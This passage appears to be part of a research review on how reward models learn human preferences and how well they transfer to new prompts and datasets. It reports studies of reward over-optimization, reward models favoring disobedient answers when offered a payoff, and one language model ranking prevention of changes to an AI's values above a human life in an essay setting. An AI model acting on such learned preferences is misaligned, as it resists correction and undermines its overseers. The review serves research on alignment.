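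A coarser approach is to ask only whether an answer passes a fixed threshold. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two thresholds, which sort answers into something like bad, normal and good. Their reward model predicts both an average score r for each answer and a standard deviation s, which reflects how much people disagree about it. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds and z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which r exceeds them, then

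s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer passes the lower one in 93% of judgments and the higher one in 69%. A normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, so s is 2 and r is 3. Adding an offset to r would change both pass rates, so using the same thresholds for every prompt also determines the offsets.

Fang and colleagues wanted to separate quality from disagreement, and didn't test selection across prompts. In one of their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% with the Bradley-Terry loss to 80.4% with thresholds, but its accuracy on a second benchmark fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Both benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt. To produce the threshold labels, the team used an existing reward model or an AI judge, rather than people, to score the answers, and placed the thresholds at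 fixed points in the distribution of those scores. The new model would learn any mistakes that the reward model or judge made in comparing answers to different prompts.

A user's reply to a chatbot can also serve as a label for the chatbot's answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort users' replies in real conversations into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks. In an initial sample, about 82% of the replies expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After excluding unclear cases and recovering some implicit approval, such as interested follow-up questions, the team had 186,000 answers labeled at four levels.

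The reward model estimates the chances that an answer's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those chances. For example, chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Because the levels mean the same thing for every prompt, the loss penalizes shifting all of a prompt's scores up or down.

To test this, the researchers used 948 other answers to measure how often a model scored an answer that pleased its user above one that didn't. The two answers usually came from different conversations. Their model did significantly better than several trained on pairs, but the test labels came from nearly the same process as its training labels, which gave it an advantage.

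Satisfaction also differs from quality. Users often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. The team corrected only 572 labels affected by such objections. Without those corrections, the smaller of its two models chose the appropriate refusal in 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with them. The reverse error is harder to catch. A user with a headache might thank the chatbot for answer D, and nothing in the conversation would show that the advice was dangerous.

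Poolwise provides a more independent test because its ratings came from annotators rather than users' replies. The larger WildReward model selected answers with an average rating of 3.24, while the averages for the other six released models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Training on a shared scale of satisfaction therefore gave it no clear advantage in choosing the answers that annotators found most helpful.

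## Do preferences learned from rankings hold for new kinds of question?

Most of the tests so far used prompts much like those in training, but people send chatbots questions that no labeler ever saw. How well a reward model copes depends on what has changed. Suppose one has trained on rankings of answers about medicines. It could then face three kinds of change:

- New prompts of a familiar kind. A user asks about antihistamines, which never came up in training. People want much the same things from the answer as before.
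- New tasks. A user has a dispute with a landlord. Some of what made a medical answer good still applies, and some doesn't.
- Conflicts between a cue and the value behind it. Labelers usually preferred answers with warnings, because warnings keep people safe. A user now asks how to pronounce "ibuprofen", and a list of warnings is no use.

A reward model that simply gives higher scores to answers that contain warnings would do well on the question about antihistamines and might do well on the one about landlords. Only the question about pronunciation would reveal the problem.

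None of the studies in this section varied the number of answers per prompt in training, and most used pairs. These studies can show how far preferences learned by comparing answers to the same prompt carry over to other questions, but not whether preferences learned from longer rankings would carry over better or worse.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models at OpenAI on about 65,000 comparisons. In each one, a labeler picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The team then tested the models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on. The 1.3-billion-parameter model matched labelers' choices 62.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model matched them 66.5% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger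 model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler could.

The language model that the team trained against these scores also summarized news almost as well as an equally large model fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter.

This is good evidence of transfer to new material, but the change was fairly small because the task was still summarizing. Labelers also agreed with each other only about 67% of the time, which means that many of the pairs were close. That makes it hard to see what a reward model has missed.

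A different test, which kept the task the same, found that the larger reward model had learned to favor length. Labelers made small edits that improved existing summaries, and the model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. Most of the test pairs didn't reveal this bias because the better summary wasn't the shorter one.

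Training a language model can create such conflicts by itself. Stiennon and colleagues optimized language models against an early reward model with increasing strength. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less as optimization increased, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The posts hadn't changed, but the summaries had drifted away from those labelers had compared to train the reward model.

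### Sixty-nine changes of question

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested new tasks and conflicts much more widely in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 pairings of a training set with a different test set, and each prompt in these sets had one good answer and one bad one. Their largest reward model started from LLaMA-30B, a now very old language model.

The reward model often transferred well to new tasks. After training on Python programming problems, it picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it picked the better answer to 75% of much harder ones. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the reward model had learned what it means to follow an instruction well.

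Tests with conflicting cues suggested that the learned preferences don't always hold for new kinds of question. In one group of tests, the prompt gave an instruction and mentioned a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it. The reward model, trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions, favored the disobedient answers. It also favored accurate answers when the prompt explicitly asked for wrong ones, and it favored answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

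To look for an explanation, the team compared the reward model with a rule that needs no preference data and picks whichever answer is more predictable under the original language model, given the prompt. Across the test sets, the reward model's choices matched this rule 70% of the time and the correct answer only 66% of the time.

A predictable answer is usually a good one, because a history question has many more wrong answers than right ones. That could explain much of the success in moving from Python to history. It's less clear that the reward model learned to use predictability itself as a cue. If it had, its mistakes should have resembled the rule's most closely when the rule worked well on the training data, and that relationship was weak. The team also suggests that training picks up whatever features are common in internet text, such as the voice of a helpful and agreeable person,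 but they found only weak support for this too.

Reward models trained directly on the same kind of data as the test averaged 94% accuracy on the 15 hardest combinations, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures. The original training pairs had never required the models to draw the necessary distinctions. Larger models transferred better to new tasks but no better to conflicts. The most successful alternative to ordinary fine-tuning looked for a single direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones. It was still near or below chance on six of the 15 combinations.

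Clymer and colleagues designed these conflicts to cause trouble, so their results don't measure how often chatbot users would run into one. But the results show that good performance on a distant task is weak evidence about which preference a reward model has learned.

### Newer benchmarks

Many of the experiments in earlier sections tested reward models on RewardBench because its prompts come from outside the models' training data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer useful for comparing the best reward models, which score above 95%. Reward models can also exploit quirks in the benchmark. In its math questions, for example, the better solutions put the final answer in a box, while the worse ones put it under a heading. For some of the harder chat questions, GPT-4 decided which answer was better, which favors reward models trained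 on GPT-4's judgments. A higher score on RewardBench may therefore reflect a preference for certain formatting or agreement with GPT-4's taste.

NVIDIA responded by collecting broader data. The new dataset has 40,476 samples, each with two answers, and covers science, code in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 languages other than English. Specialists judged the technical material. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark where the previous best had been about 70%. That fits the idea that a wider range of prompts improves transfer. But NVIDIA also used stricter checks on annotators and a starting model with 70 billion parameters, so we can't attribute the whole gain to breadth.

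RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), replaced the original RewardBench prompts with new ones written by people. A reward model usually has to score one good answer above three bad ones. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original, partly because a random guess is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Kaufmann and colleagues chose RewardBench 2 as the main test of their reward models on unfamiliar data because its scores correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in practice.

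*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides its benchmark into 49 scenarios because an average can hide a lot of variation between topics. Of these, 37 test helpfulness, in areas such as translation and role-playing, and 12 test harmlessness, in areas such as privacy and self-harm. The prompts came from real users, 14 language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 graded them. The best reward models performed fairly evenly across the helpfulness tasks but erratically on harmlessness. In scenarios involving sex, some exceeded 70% while others did worse than guessing, and all were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

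Skill at judging helpfulness didn't carry over to harmlessness either:

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% |

Among the ten best models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on safety, with a correlation of −0.57. A refusal is often both the safest and the least helpful answer, so preferences learned for one goal can produce wrong rankings for the other.

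Starling's developers trained it on rankings of several answers instead of separate pairs. It had the best overall result of any reward model tested that outputs a score directly, though its accuracy varied widely between harmlessness scenarios. The rankings may not be the reason it did best, because Starling was also much larger than most of its rivals and learned from different prompts. Zhou and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the number of answers because they tested finished models, all of which are now outdated.

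Users also want different things from the same kind of answer. On *RMGAP*, where the best answer depends on the preference expressed in the prompt, the most accurate of 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49.27% of the time. The benchmark includes two rewordings of each prompt because people often express the same preference in different ways.

### Trained on one dataset, tested on another

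Benchmark scores mix together many differences between reward models. A cleaner approach is to train the same model on one preference dataset and test it on another that is supposed to measure the same quality. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. All their training examples were pairs. For reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the original helpfulness labels, the results were:

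| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every reward model did better than guessing on the datasets it wasn't trained on, but the best result on each dataset came from the model trained on it. Transfer was worst from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 beat the 50% expected from guessing by only about half as much as the model trained on Anthropic Helpful did.

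Across both goals and two families of models, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered scores by an average of 5.2 percentage points, with drops of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness average is low partly because of one odd result. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe answers, a reward model trained on the RAIL dataset scored 96.5%, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. The preferred answer is usually the shorter one in both datasets, which may have helped the RAIL-trained model. If so, good transfer between datasets doesn't guarantee that a reward model has learned the intended value.

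Poor transfer is just as hard to interpret. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's on average, and its preferred answers are about seven times as long. The judges also differ: people simply chose between answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded the strength of each preference for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback. If GPT-4 and Anthropic's labelers disagree about which answer is better, no reward model can agree with both, however well it generalizes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't separate these causes.

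*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a slightly different set of three datasets. In most cases, the reward model trained on a dataset did best on that dataset's held-out pairs.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its theory is that a reward model needs both wide score gaps and training comparisons that connect to the ones it will be used on. The researchers tested this by freezing a Llama model and training only a simple scoring layer on top, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They evaluated the results on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produced reasonably wide gaps but connected poorly to the test data, and both did worse than SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums.

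This is a looser version of the problem that arises when people never compare poems with code. By this account, more answers to the headache question would add comparisons without bringing the data much closer to landlord disputes, unless the new answers happened to vary in ways that matter for those disputes too.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, including text about medicines and landlords. Some of its skill on new questions must come from that training. Clymer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out concepts the language model already has, since the preference data is tiny compared with the original training text.

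In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs for each. Replacing a Llama 3 model, the usual choice at the time, with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%.

Earlier training of the same model made a similar difference. Two reward models were trained on the same preference data. The one built on the raw Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, and the one built on a version that had first learned to imitate good conversations scored 84.2. The gain was largest on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.9%, while accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed. A developer who looked only at the second reward model might conclude that it had learned to judge safety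 from the preference pairs, when much of that ability came from the earlier training.

However, a better starting model could just be better at learning what labelers want, in which case the preferences would still come from the labelers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that some preferences come from the base model.

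The method is to give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". The same developer used the same preference data to build a reward model on Llama, which gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

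The researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the prompt. In the 27 that asked for something good, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. In the 27 that asked for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed, which fits the same difference in values. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. Llama's probabilities for possible answers leaned toward "Freedom" and Gemma's toward "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

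They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical pairs and settings. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the difference was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Across runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. They varied the number of pairs but not the number of answers to each prompt.

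One-word answers are a narrow test, and probably few labelers have compared "Love" with "Freedom". That rarity makes the result relevant to new kinds of question. When the comparisons don't settle which answer is better, a reward model still has to score each one, and the base model's leanings can determine the scores.

Penalizing a reward model when its internal activity drifts far from where it started may improve transfer, but it doesn't help every model. Le and colleagues used this penalty in their main experiments, where they trained large reward models on labels from a smaller one. For a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. For a Qwen model, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 59.4% to 56.8%. Too strong a penalty also worked less well, since the model still has to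 change in order to learn.

A reward model that stays close to its base model probably keeps features that are useful on unfamiliar prompts, but it may also keep the base model's values. Christian and colleagues saw a striking gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The developers of those reward models had used a related technique to preserve the base model's abilities, but Christian and colleagues caution that showing the technique was responsible would take more targeted experiments.

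### Turning comparisons into rules

If people's comparisons reflect general values, researchers should be able to state those values as rules and apply the rules to other questions. They have tried this in several ways, all starting from pairs of answers.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model read pairs of answers and propose reasons for each choice. They group similar reasons, drop duplicates, and test how well each remaining rule reproduces people's choices. The best rules form a short "constitution". A language model then judges the pairs again using only the constitution, and the method succeeds if the model's choices match the original ones. They tested the method on artificial preferences with known rules, and on human choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset from people in many countries.

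The obvious objection is that the language model already has a good idea of what people like. It can judge a landlord dispute sensibly using a rule as vague as "prefer the more helpful answer", even though that rule contains almost no information about landlord disputes. The model's existing knowledge would then explain why the rule works on new kinds of question, and the comparisons would have contributed little.

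Findeis and colleagues partly address this. They also ran the method on data with the preferences reversed, so that the answer people had liked less counted as the better one. A judge relying on its own preferences does badly on such data, and the extracted rules made it considerably more accurate. That improvement had to come from the comparisons, so the rules can carry information about a dataset. The result doesn't show that the rules hold for other kinds of question.

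*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The method turns the difference between two answers into a list of numbers, which a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks into a few recognizable features. A language model describes each feature in words, but a simple statistical model predicts which answer people prefer. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what an ordinary, opaque reward model could predict.

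Some of these features were liked in some datasets and disliked in others. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Chatbot Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A rule extracted from Reddit could therefore accurately describe what Reddit users want and still wrongly predict preferences in HH-RLHF. This would also explain some of the losses when Le and colleagues moved reward models between datasets.

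Xie and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of generality in *Auto-Rubric*. For each prompt, a language model proposes criteria, checks whether they pick the preferred answer, and revises them if they don't. The method then selects a small set that covers as many different considerations as possible with little repetition. Using criteria drawn from only 70 pairs, Qwen3-8B judged answers on standard benchmarks better than some fully trained reward models.

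That result is useful for anyone who can't afford many labels, but it suggests that the comparisons themselves taught little. Seventy choices between two answers carry at most 70 bits of information, which is far too little to specify what makes an answer good across chat, mathematics and safety. Nearly all of that knowledge must have already been in the language models that wrote and applied the criteria. The comparisons probably helped select which of the models' existing standards to use.

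General rules can also fail, as the general rubrics for research reports did. A fairer test would extract rules from one dataset and apply them to a very different one, then repeat the process with the original labels shuffled. The difference between the two runs would show how much the comparisons contributed. A third run, with rules taken from longer rankings, would show whether the extra answers made the rules more general.

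### The same choice in an essay and on Reddit

A language model trained with a reward model's scores may also express different preferences in different settings. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving a million dollars or saving 100 elephants. Sometimes the models answered directly, and sometimes they had to make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

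The researchers ranked 50 outcomes in each of the five settings. On average, 60.8% of the outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two settings. The figure was 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70% for both Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This measure can make it sound as though most of the models' values changed with the setting, because it counts a difference between any two of the five settings, which form ten pairs. When each outcome was compared separately in each pair, 21.9% of the ranks differed significantly. The rankings as a whole stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, and nuclear war, for example, remained unattractive in the school essay setting.

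The smaller changes can still matter. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. When it simply answered the question, it didn't do so for any region. The implied rates of exchange between outcomes changed as well. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was about two and a half times the lowest. (Comparisons leave a constant free here too, so the researchers fixed the value of "no change" at zero in every setting.)

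These shifts were much larger than ordinary variation. In a related experiment, where models compared countries on qualities such as beauty and life expectancy, Llama-3.3-70B's preferences differed significantly between settings in 37% of tests. Rewording the question produced such differences in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness of the model's answers did so in 5%.

The study provides no evidence that training on comparisons within fixed prompts caused this result, although people who learn the value of symbols in fixed pairs do misjudge them in new pairs. The researchers changed only the setting in which finished models made their choices. They didn't train any models or vary the number of answers per prompt, and the five models came from four companies with different training methods. Attributing the result to dense ranking would require comparing models that differed only in how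 many answers labelers had ranked.

Other explanations are more likely. Trhlik and colleagues suspect the cause is pretraining, because models from different developers moved in the same direction. In the country experiment, all five models rated countries in the Global South relatively higher when writing a video script, and those in the Global North relatively higher when just answering. The models learned from text by Reddit users, journalists and students, who have different opinions, and a request for a Reddit post may bring out the opinions of people who write them. The researchers also can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A model that writes what a typical student would write may be following the instruction correctly.

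To test whether dense ranking has any effect, a developer could train two copies of the same language model, one on long rankings and the other on pairs of answers to the same prompts. Both copies would then make these choices in all five settings.
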